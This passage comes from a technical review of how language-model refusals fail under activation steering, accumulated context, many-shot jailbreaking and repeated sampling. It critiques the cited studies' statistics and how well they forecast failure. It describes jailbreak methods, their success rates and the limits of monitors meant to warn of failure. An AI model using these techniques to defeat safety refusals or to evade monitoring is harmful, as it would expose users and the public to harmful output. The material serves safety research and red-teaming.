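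They then pushed only the first token of the harmless reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens stayed in that basin without further pushes. This is the closest match so far to the picture of a ball in one of two valleys, but it rests on one harmless and one harmful request. The researchers pushed the model only towards refusal, and they did not vary the pressure on it. The later tokens may also have stayed in the basin because the reply already opened with a refusal, and the model generates each token based on the text before it.

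Their stronger evidence comes from steering English text towards Chinese. They adjusted each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On text from outside Wikipedia, 6.6 percent of the resulting tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed strength they found. So the basins help predict the effect of steering, at least for languages.

A flat area is weaker evidence of stability than the term "stable region" suggests. Take the formula $y = 1/(1 + e^{-10x})$. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.8 changes $y$ by less than 0.001, while lowering it from 0.1 to −0.1 takes $y$ from 0.73 to 0.27. The formula has two flat areas and a steep boundary, but it doesn't describe change over time, so it can't show recovery from a disturbance. If refusal is only a steep threshold on a projection of the activations, an experimenter who mixes the activations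 of a refused and an accepted request would see the same shape.

### Feedback through the text

Treating each generated token as a time step avoids several problems of treating each layer as one. The model applies the same weights at every token, a reply can run for thousands of tokens, and random sampling adds noise. Most importantly, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so a slip towards compliance could make further compliance more likely, or it could prompt a correction.

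The state is harder to define because the model's only input is the text so far. That text only grows, so the full state never returns to an earlier value. A stable state can exist only in some summary of the text, such as a projection or the share of recent replies that are refusals.

A small invented model shows what the feedback would have to do. Let $m_t$ describe the reply at turn $t$, from −1 for firm refusal to 1 for full compliance:

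$$m_{t+1} = \tanh(k\,m_t + h)$$

Here $h$ is the pressure from the user, $k$ is how strongly each reply follows the one before, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, $m$ has one stable value for every $h$, which rises smoothly from refusal to compliance as the pressure grows. With $k = 2$, refusal and compliance are both stable when $h = 0$, and the refusing state disappears at a fold when $h$ reaches about 0.53. The share of a small deviation from the refusing state that survives one turn, $k(1 - m^2)$, rises from 0.17 at $h = 0$ to 0.71 at $h = 0.5$, and reaches 1 at the fold.

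So feedback can cause a bifurcation only if it is strong enough, and we can find out how strong it is in a real conversation only by measuring it.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a restoring force over turns. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user made increasingly conflicting demands over eight turns. At each turn they measured $D_t$, the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. It levelled off. They then fitted a line to the changes:

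$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. In runs without reminders of the original instructions, $b$ was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B.

These slopes do not establish a restoring force. If every $D_t$ were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, the expected slope would be −1, and the fitted line would explain half the variance of the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 49 percent. In the earlier equation, $\varphi = 1 + b$ is about −0.05, so almost nothing carried over from one turn to the next. Either the model recovered almost completely within a turn or the values were never linked, and lag-1 autocorrelation would be of little use in both cases. Each conversation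 also has only eight turns, which give seven changes.

The levelling off is still evidence that divergence need not keep accumulating. But the task was about writing style, and Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical settings to future work.

Models do drift in other conversations. *The Assistant Axis* reports that measurements of how closely a model keeps to its assistant character often fell during conversations about philosophy or therapy and stayed steady during coding. In some writing conversations, they started low and then rose. That rise could be a recovery, but changes in the user's messages could also have caused it without any restoring force. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. A model in that state would not necessarily refuse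 harmful requests.

### Recovery during steering

The most direct evidence of a restoring force over tokens comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered models towards irrelevant subjects and found that a model sometimes returned to its task while the steering continued. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

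The researchers gave five models 38 requests to explain how to do something. They chose the disturbances with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of features, many of which people can interpret. At every generated token, they added the direction of one unrelated feature to the model's activations. For example, they added a feature for body positions while the model answered a question about probability. They tuned the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the attempts and marked where a reply explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

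Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of 4,877 replies. In 3.8 percent of all replies, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. For the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, that figure was below 1 percent. In the probability example, the score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt still mentioned an unrelated law of optics.

Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. Steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 percent, so the effect did not depend on the autoencoder. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features they had linked to self-correction, the rate fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Switching off random features with similar activity did not lower it.

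Another control makes it less likely that the model was detecting the steering itself. When an unsteered model continued the off-topic openings of steered replies, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for a steered model on the same questions. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, which means the feedback comes through the text. Steering makes the correction less likely to succeed.

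Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. For 447 successful recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after the restart with new text that the model wrote under the same steering. The new text scored 8.7 on average with no opening supplied and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic opening of matching length, while the text after a real restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, the sample included only recoveries in which the later attempt had improved, while the new text was not selected for improvement. This favours the real restarts and may account for some of the remaining half.

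The 3.8 percent may also understate total recovery, since it excludes replies that drifted back without explicit acknowledgment. The researchers tried a broader judge but did not use it for their results because it scored gradual recoveries much higher than a human did.

### From recovery to refusal

In these recoveries, the model returns to the user's task, which in a jailbreak is the harmful request. A model that resists distraction might therefore return to complying when a developer steers it towards refusal. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with steering used for safety, but they did not test steering towards harmful content.

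The theory also requires recovery to slow as pressure grows, but the frequency of restarts doesn't measure how fast a model recovers. When the researchers applied ten steering strengths to Llama-3.3-70B, successful recoveries were most common at an intermediate strength. Weak steering seldom pushed the model off topic, so there was little to recover from, and strong steering made its output repetitive. Even at the peak, only about six replies contained a restart. Measuring the recovery rate would require timing how long the model takes to return after a push of known size.

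Context can apparently change how often a model recovers. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track when it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A hostile conversation might make a model less likely to return to refusing, which would make accumulated context a plausible control parameter.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) offers partial support. It reports that context unrelated to safety changed how often a fixed attack succeeded, and that the average position of the activations along a refusal-related axis changed with the success rate. The paper does not claim that the axis causes the change in success rate. It also doesn't measure how quickly the activations return after being disturbed, so the shift in their position could mean that a stable state is weakening or only that the model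 has moved closer to a fixed threshold.

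## Sudden refusal failure from steadily accumulating context

Each example a user adds to a prompt can move a model closer to the threshold at which it stops refusing. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question. A few exchanges rarely work, but with enough of them the model continues the pattern. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried up to 48 exchanges on Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of a given harmful reply rose smoothly with the number of exchanges, even though short attacks seldom got past the model's refusals.

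Two research groups have derived equations in which a smooth build-up like this produces a sudden switch. In both sets of equations, behaviour changes when one quantity overtakes another, and no stable state has to disappear.

### Evidence for a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "the assistant in this conversation is a psychopath". Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, which is how plausible the concept was before any evidence. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, their equation is

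$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is 50 percent. $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The starting value $b$ is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. An ideal reasoner would count every example equally ($\alpha = 0$), but in language models later examples count for less, so $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

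Behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero, after

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b + a\,m}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, all in character, and repeated this at many steering strengths. They fitted the four constants to some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others.

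The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the switching point $N^*$, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively. The equation also worked for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to take on a persona.

These are persona questions with one-word answers, not requests that a model might refuse. The correlations are also weaker evidence of forecasting than they appear, because the researchers held out steering strengths rather than later examples. They did not show that the first 20 examples predict what happens at the fortieth. They fitted the equation to averages over 100 random prompts, and it matches the raw data less well, so a single conversation could depart from the curve. The equation fails under very strong steering, where the answers drift towards 50–50 whatever the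 prompt contains.

A good fit also does not show that the model holds anything like a belief. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to a task in which Llama-3.1-8B read random walks through a network of 16 words and predicted a possible next word. The shape of the network became visible in the activations as the model's predictions improved. When the prompt mixed walks from two networks equally, the activations represented both at once. The researchers concluded that the model was both inferring the overall structure and copying recent transitions. For forecasting, the mechanism matters less than whether the log-odds keep following the curve.

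### Smooth log-odds, sharp behaviour

Suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. The log-odds are then $-6 + \sqrt{N}$:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the new behaviour | Variance of the yes-or-no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.002 |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.045 |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 81 | 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

The log-odds rise by 3 from each row to the next, but the probability rises by less than 5 percentage points in the first step and by about 45 in each of the others. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds makes the switch happen at 9 examples instead of 36, and steering that subtracts 3 delays it to 81.

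How the software picks tokens also affects whether a smooth change inside the model looks gradual or sudden. At a sampling temperature of 1, the probability climbs from 5 to 95 percent between about 9 and 80 examples. At 0.3, it makes the same climb between 26 and 47 examples. Under greedy decoding, the answer flips in one step just after the 36th example.

The last column gives $p(1-p)$, the variance of the outcome if someone ran the same prompt many times and scored each reply 0 or 1. It rises a hundredfold between the first row and the midpoint, although nothing is recovering more slowly. Ecologists have seen similar false alarms before smooth changes. The rise would also be a poor warning here because the variance depends only on $p$. By the second row, the variance is 18 times its starting value, but about one reply in 21 is already a failure.

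Lag-1 autocorrelation helps to distinguish this pattern from a fold bifurcation. If each reply is drawn independently, successive outcomes are uncorrelated once the analyst removes the rising trend. Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule that both variance and autocorrelation must rise would then correctly rule out a fold.

Measuring variance in probabilities rather than log-odds can create a false signal even without any sampling. If conversations differ slightly, so that their log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 at every stage, the standard deviation of their probabilities is about 0.1 percentage points in the first row, 2.3 in the second and 12.5 at the midpoint. A plot of the probabilities would therefore show a steep rise in variance even though the variance of the log-odds is constant. A fold would raise both the variance and the autocorrelation of the log-odds, so the log-odds are the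 better quantity to test.

### Extrapolating to the point of failure

A smooth rise in log-odds would allow a forecast by extrapolation, as a steadily falling refusal projection would.

With the numbers in the table, the log-odds climb from −6 to −2 over the first 16 examples, and the model still refuses about 88 percent of the time. A straight line through those two points crosses zero at 24 examples, well before the true value of 36. If the forecaster uses the right kind of curve but sets $\alpha$ to 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimate is 44, and with 0.6 it is 31. So even with perfect measurements, a forecaster could tell that failure was getting closer but would be unsure of when it would happen by a dozen examples or more.

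The choice of curve is an open problem with real data too. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) reports that curves that level off at both ends fit learning from examples better than a plain power law, which levels off at only one end. Ackerman and Panickssery projected when real refusals would fail by estimating how likely a harmful reply had to become before jailbreaks began to succeed, then extending the fitted trend to that level. For a model with extra training against the attack, the projected failure lay far beyond the longest prompt the model could read, so they could not check the projection.

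Refusals are also harder to score than yes-or-no answers, because a model can refuse in many ways. One proxy is the log-probability of a standard refusal phrase. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this with "I can't" on Llama-3.2-3B. When one prompt that the model refused was compared with one that it accepted, the log-probability was higher for the refused prompt about 76 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. A usable forecast would need to be much more accurate than this.

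Such scores can still reveal large changes that a reader of the replies would miss. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared 658 prompts with rewritten versions, using only rewritten prompts that drew no detectable refusal. The log-probability of one fixed refusal sentence was about −24.5 on the originals and −8.4 on the rewritten prompts. The sentence was some ten million times more likely on the rewritten prompts, but its probability was still only about one in 4,300. The probability of refusal could likewise fall unnoticed while a model kept refusing.

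Some evidence suggests that refusal responds to steering as the equation describes. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength of their refusal directions, refusal rates rose and then levelled off. They designed their test set to start at a 50 percent refusal rate, so the results show at most the upper half of an S-curve. They did not vary the number of examples in the prompt, which is the part of the equation that matters most for a conversation.

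### Competition for attention

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, start with a single attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. They represent each kind of content as a vector, such as $B$ for desirable output and $D$ for undesirable output. The head averages the vectors for everything in the conversation so far, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest one. The next output is the kind of content whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

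If the conversation so far consists of items $P_1, P_2, \dots$, the number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one is

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. This version comes from Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours desirable output. The denominator measures how much each new desirable output favours the undesirable kind. $T_{\text{eff}}$ sets how narrowly attention focuses on similar content, and *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) distinguishes it from the sampling temperature.

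Desirable output makes undesirable output more likely when $B \cdot D$ exceeds $B \cdot B$, which is possible if $D$ is the longer vector. In an example from the 2025 paper, the prompt is $(0.383, -0.321)$, $B$ is $(0.820, 0)$, $D$ is $(0.866, 0.500)$ and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. The prompt adds 0.196 to the desirable side, and each desirable output adds 0.074 to the undesirable side. The ratio is 2.65, so three desirable outputs are enough to outweigh the prompt, and the fourth output is undesirable. Johnson and Huo call the tipping point "hard-wired" because the prompt and the model's training determine every term before the reply begins.

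No stable state is lost in this example. A delayed switch requires $B \cdot D > B \cdot B$, in which case desirable output was never self-sustaining, even though it lasted for a while. If $B \cdot B$ is larger, a model that starts with desirable output never switches. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the derivation to many layers. The switch still happens when a smoothly changing difference, $x = r\cdot(D - B)$, changes sign, where $r$ is the activation that determines the next output. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tracked a similar difference through the layers of a 12-billion-parameter model. They found that it grew about 400-fold with "no instability of any kind".

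### How well the formula predicts

The first test covered six models and three questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come at once or after a delay in 16 of 18 cases. A rule that always predicts undesirable output at once was right in 13. The three extra cases are weak support for the formula, because even if the two rules disagreed only on those three, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

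The comparison may also overstate the formula's accuracy. Johnson and Huo predicted an immediate switch when the activations after the first generated token were closer to $D$ than to $B$, by dot product. They used the same test to decide when a switch had occurred, so agreement on the immediate cases is nearly guaranteed. But they also had the generated sentences classified separately by meaning. In two cases, the activations indicated undesirable output but every sentence was acceptable. Both involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat".

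The models in that test had 124 to 410 million parameters. Later work added one with 12 billion, and the score became 19 of 21, but Johnson and Huo compared it only with a 50 percent baseline, although the trivial rule had already reached 72 percent on the smaller set. None of these models had been trained to refuse, so they could produce bad answers but could not show a refusal failure. Most of them also switched immediately, so a monitor could give a warning only by assessing the prompt before the model answered.

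The direction from $B$ to $D$ partly overlaps with refusal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, its cosine similarity with a refusal direction computed by Arditi and colleagues' method was 0.38 to 0.65 for the three contested questions and 0.04 for a question about the capital of France.

Johnson and Huo studied longer conversations, analysing 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content labelled undesirable was the best predictor of an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.7), while conversation length had no clear effect. They argue that no competing account predicts this pattern, but the belief equation predicts something similar, since only examples that support the concept count as evidence. The analysis used message labels but no activations, so it cannot show which mechanism was at work. It also lacks a comparison group, because all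 the participants had reported harm.

Undesirable replies in these chats had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.09, compared with −0.07 after random shuffling within conversations. This is evidence that bad replies tend to follow one another, but not of critical slowing down, which would require the autocorrelation to rise before the first bad reply.

### What happens when the pressure stops

The two accounts make different predictions about variance and recovery:

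| Account | Variance of the internal score | Variance of repeated outcomes | Return to the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief dynamics | No trend | Rises until the midpoint | Once contrary evidence is strong enough, whatever its order |
| Competition for attention | None under greedy decoding | Rises near a tie if sampling is random | Later, the more bad output has accumulated |
| Fold with two stable states | Rises | Rises as chance failures become likelier | Only after the pressure falls well below the failure point |

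The attention formula's worked example shows how a delay can arise without a fold. After one undesirable output, the user has to repeat the original prompt twice before desirable output returns. After ten undesirable outputs, the user has to repeat it 19 times, because every undesirable output stays in the conversation and attracts attention.

Even the belief equation can produce an apparent gap between failure and recovery. Its derivation applies the same discount to all examples, so in the earlier illustration the log-odds with mixed evidence are $-6$ plus the net number of supporting examples divided by the square root of the total. With only supporting examples, the model switches at 36. If the user continues to 81 and then adds contrary examples, the model switches back after 21 of them. A plot of behaviour against net evidence would therefore show failure at 36 and recovery at 60, although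 the equation has only one solution for any given prompt. Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixed evidence on the persona questions, so this gap is derived from the equation, not observed in an experiment.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured recovery directly, though on factual questions. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer over several turns and then withdrew the pressure. Shnaidman calls the amount by which the wrong answer remains more probable than it was without any pressure the "hysteresis gap". On one of the two question sets, Mistral-7B's gap was still 66 percentage points after a request to ignore the earlier pressure. Appeals that left the conversation intact restored the original behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the turns that contained the pressure restored it in all 14.

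The result does not require two stable states, although the name suggests them. Asking the model to ignore the pressure leaves all the persuasive text in the prompt, so the control parameter has not returned to its old value. Deleting the persuasive text almost guarantees recovery, since the prompt is the model's only input.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of harmful requests and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. On one set of requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal but only 33 percent of the time after complying. If each reply depends only on the previous one, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.57, so the effect of a reply is substantial but fades quickly, with about a tenth of it remaining after four turns.

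Part of the carry-over may come from the requests themselves. Simhi and colleagues placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the next even if the earlier request has no influence on it. When they shuffled the requests, the carry-over shrank. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but shuffling also makes neighbouring requests less similar, which would have the same effect.

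A cleaner experiment would give a model the same compliant and refusing examples in two orders, followed by a growing number of neutral turns. The belief equation predicts that the order will make no difference. If the model merely weights recent text more heavily, the order should matter at first, but its effect should fade as neutral turns accumulate. If the model has two stable states, the effect should persist.

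## Refusal failure by chance under repeated sampling

A model can also stop refusing when nothing has accumulated over the conversation. If someone sends the same harmful request in a hundred separate conversations, all starting from the same state, the model may refuse 99 times and comply once because the software samples tokens at random. On this hypothesis, the barrier between refusing and complying has a constant height, and a failure is a chance crossing. This would be a noise-induced transition, like the ball jumping between two unchanging valleys.

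Larsen measured how often such flips happen with plain harmful requests. At a temperature of 1, with only the random seed changing, 13 to 24 percent of prompts got different verdicts over five runs, depending on the model. Part of this is measurement error, since 5 to 12 percent of prompts still flipped at temperature zero, where the replies should be identical. Rounding differences in the hardware probably explain some of those flips, and the judge model explains others. For Qwen 2.5, the judge gave mixed verdicts on 9 of 154 prompts whose five replies matched exactly. The flips also clustered where the rules are unclear. Verdicts changed on 89 percent of the requests involving copyright, but on none of the 15 about self-harm.

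### The barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, turned the idea into a formula. Biroli gave models many randomly varied versions of each harmful request and sampled replies to each version. The probability that one reply is unsafe is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right)$$

The request sets $\alpha$, the part of the barrier that doesn't change with temperature. Biroli pictures it as a bottleneck, with few routes from a refusal to a harmful reply. The second part, $\eta$, is the height of a hill that differs between versions of the request and is easier to cross at a higher sampling temperature $T$. The "min" keeps the probability from exceeding 1.

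Across requests, $\alpha$ follows a bell curve. For any one request, $\eta$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$, so low hills are common and high ones rare. Five numbers then describe a model: the average and spread of $\alpha$, the average and spread of $\log\beta$, and the correlation between the two. Averaging over all versions of a request, and ignoring the cap at 1, gives

$$\langle p\rangle = e^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty \beta e^{-\beta\eta}\,e^{-\eta/T}\,d\eta = e^{-\alpha}\,\frac{\beta T}{1+\beta T}$$

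The effective barrier, $E = -\log\langle p\rangle$, combines both parts in one number. It averages 4.40 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a request with that barrier, refusal has a chance of $e^{-4.40}$, or about 1.2 percent, of failing on each attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-0.0123)^{100}$, or about 71 percent.

| Model | Average $\alpha$ | Average effective barrier | Spread between requests | Chance per attempt at the average barrier |
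|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.68 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |

The table includes the 7-billion-parameter Qwen before and after fine-tuning. Biroli varied the requests equally strongly for both versions, so the rise from 0.72 to 4.40 is good evidence that fine-tuning builds the barrier. Biroli chose the strength of the variations separately for each of the four fine-tuned models, aiming for similar failure rates, so the table can't be used to rank them by safety.

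The spread of barriers across requests matters as much as the average barrier. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a request whose barrier is one spread above the average has a 0.2 percent chance of refusal failure per attempt and a 19 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 attempts. For a request whose barrier is one spread below the average, at least one failure within 100 attempts is almost certain.

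### Forecasting the failure rate

Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 versions of each of 400 requests and predicted the share of requests that would produce no failure in up to 10,000 attempts. In the two Qwen models tested this way, the predicted share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. But the fit used 300 sampled replies to each version, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts the prediction covered.

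In a second test, Biroli used data at $T = 1$ to predict the smaller Qwen model's failure rates at four temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. For a version of a request with $\alpha = 2.14$ and $\eta = 2.26$, the failure rate is 1.2 percent at $T = 1$, and the formula predicts 0.13 percent at $T = 0.5$ and 2.6 percent at $T = 1.5$. If temperature acted on the whole barrier, the predictions would be 0.015 and 5.3 percent, respectively. That simpler rule overstated the effect of temperature in the experiment, and Biroli's formula cut the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

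Larsen's results fit this less well. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at the highest temperature, where a barrier of this kind should be easiest to cross. Larsen suggests that very random replies may be too incoherent to engage with the request. The experiments also differ in that Larsen used unaltered requests and counted partial answers separately.

Forecasts of this sort do not need a barrier. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from the fact that if refusal of a request fails with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the model refuses all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. This probability falls exponentially with $k$, but its average over many requests falls more slowly because requests with a low $p$ tend to be refused for longer. If half the requests have a $p$ of 10 percent and half a $p$ of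 0.1 percent, the model refuses about 45 percent of requests on all of the first 100 attempts and 18 percent on all of the first 1,000. The average at each $k$ depends only on how $p$ varies between requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore assume a flexible standard distribution for $p$ (the Beta distribution) and fit it to the data. In their main method, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts follows from the share that survive a smaller number $n$:

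$$S(N) = S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The value of $a$ comes from the fit. If $a = 0.4$ and 30 percent of requests survive 100 attempts, about 12 percent would survive 1,000. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Biroli's law did better at larger numbers of attempts. On the two Qwen models, the Beta method was typically off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

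*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast a slightly different risk, that of the worst of many different queries. The method estimates each query's probability of producing a given behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and extends the trend among the ten riskiest to larger numbers of queries. Forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to show a developer that a failure unseen in testing will probably appear in use.

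### Why no warning builds up

None of these methods can predict when a failure will happen. If every attempt is a new conversation, the model's activations on the fiftieth can't reflect the first 49. At 1.2 percent per attempt, the first failure takes 81 attempts on average, but about one series in 20 fails within the first four, and another one in 20 has no failure after 242. Even after 100 refusals in a row, the chance of failure on the next attempt is still 1.2 percent. The outcomes have no autocorrelation and no trend in variance.

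A company that handles 100,000 such attempts could still expect about 1,230 failures, give or take 35. It could predict the failure rate to within a few percent, but not when any single failure would occur.

When the observer doesn't know a request's failure rate, a run of refusals is mildly reassuring. Feng and colleagues simulate a population of requests with an average failure rate of 9 percent. By their formula, a request from that population that has been refused 100 times in a row has an expected failure rate of 0.4 percent, because most requests with high failure rates would have failed by then. The refusals lower the observer's estimate without changing the request's actual failure rate.

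Activations contain information about the failure rate. Biroli trained a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On requests outside its training data, the probe explained 69 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the failure rate between versions of the same request. The best figure for each of the five models ranged from 19 to 76 percent. So a monitor could flag a version with an unusually high failure rate before any reply begins. It could not predict which of a hundred replies to that version will be harmful, because all hundred start from the same activations and differ only once the software begins sampling tokens.

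### What a good fit leaves open

Biroli calls the energy landscape a postulate, and the law's success is weak evidence for it, because any mechanism that gives the same spread of failure rates gives the same curve, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives similar curves from a different landscape, in which each possible reply has an energy and the unsafe replies occupy certain valleys. It also derives them from a minimal probability model with no landscape.

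The two groups explain differently why the share of surviving requests sometimes starts to fall exponentially. Halder and colleagues attribute this to attacks strong enough to leave even the safest requests with some minimum risk. Biroli attributes it to the short list of test requests, since the request that is hardest to break eventually dominates the average. The explanations are compatible, because any finite list on which every request can fail has a minimum risk. Biroli's is easier to check, and in random subsets of the data, the exponential fall began later when the subset was larger.

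Sampling a single token can produce numbers like these. If a refusing first token scores 4.4 points higher than a compliant one, the sampling formula gives a 1.2 percent chance of compliance at $T = 1$, the same as an effective barrier of 4.40. The temperature test is evidence against this simplest version, in which temperature would act on the whole gap. But the constant factor $e^{-\alpha}$ could reflect anything that still has to happen after the model begins to comply, such as giving enough detail for the judge to call the reply harmful, rather than a bottleneck in activation space.

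Biroli looked for the landscape inside the model. The replies formed two groups along a direction trained to separate safe from unsafe replies, but such a direction would tend to show two groups whether or not a barrier lies between them. Biroli also steered the model along this direction. Large pushes changed the failure rate, but a push as large as the natural differences between versions had about a thirtieth of the effect expected from the correlation. Altering the input had roughly the expected effect. The single direction therefore seems to reflect the cause of the failure rate without containing most of that cause.

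The measured barrier also depends on which judge labels the replies. The judge used for the 4.40 figure flagged replies too readily. When Biroli checked replies from the smaller Qwen model by hand, only 14 percent of those it had flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter judge raises the average barrier to 6.07, and requiring both judges to flag a reply raises it to 6.74. At the average barrier, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts then falls from 71 percent to 21 percent with the stricter judge and 11 percent with both. The law's form is more reliable than its constants, because it still extrapolated well with the stricter labels.

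Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured a barrier more directly, in models stuck repeating the same text. The barrier is how far the repeating token's score exceeds that of its closest competitor, which anyone with access to the model can measure. The chance of escaping the loop varied with temperature as expected from the size of this barrier. The barrier also grew as the loop continued, making escape harder, and then levelled off. If something similar happens within a conversation, each refusal would raise the barrier to complying on the next turn. Simhi and colleagues' finding that refusals tend to follow refusals is compatible with this.

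Assuming a constant barrier is therefore reasonable across separate conversations but doubtful within a single one. Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks, in which the attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt. If the barrier starts at 4.40 and falls by 0.4 after each turn, the chance of failure rises from 1.2 percent on the first turn to 45 percent on the tenth. Nearly half of all such conversations fail on turns eight to ten. The exact turn is still random, but a monitor that could measure the barrier would give a useful warning.

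### The double well in reasoning

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) applies the picture of two valleys to a model's reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh recorded activations at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models, and reduced each activation to 40 numbers. They then fitted a switching linear model with four regimes. Within each regime, the next activation is a linear function of the current one plus noise. After each sentence, the system stays in its regime or switches to another, with probabilities estimated from the data. On new chains, this model explained about 68 percent of the variance, compared with 51 percent for a single linear rule.

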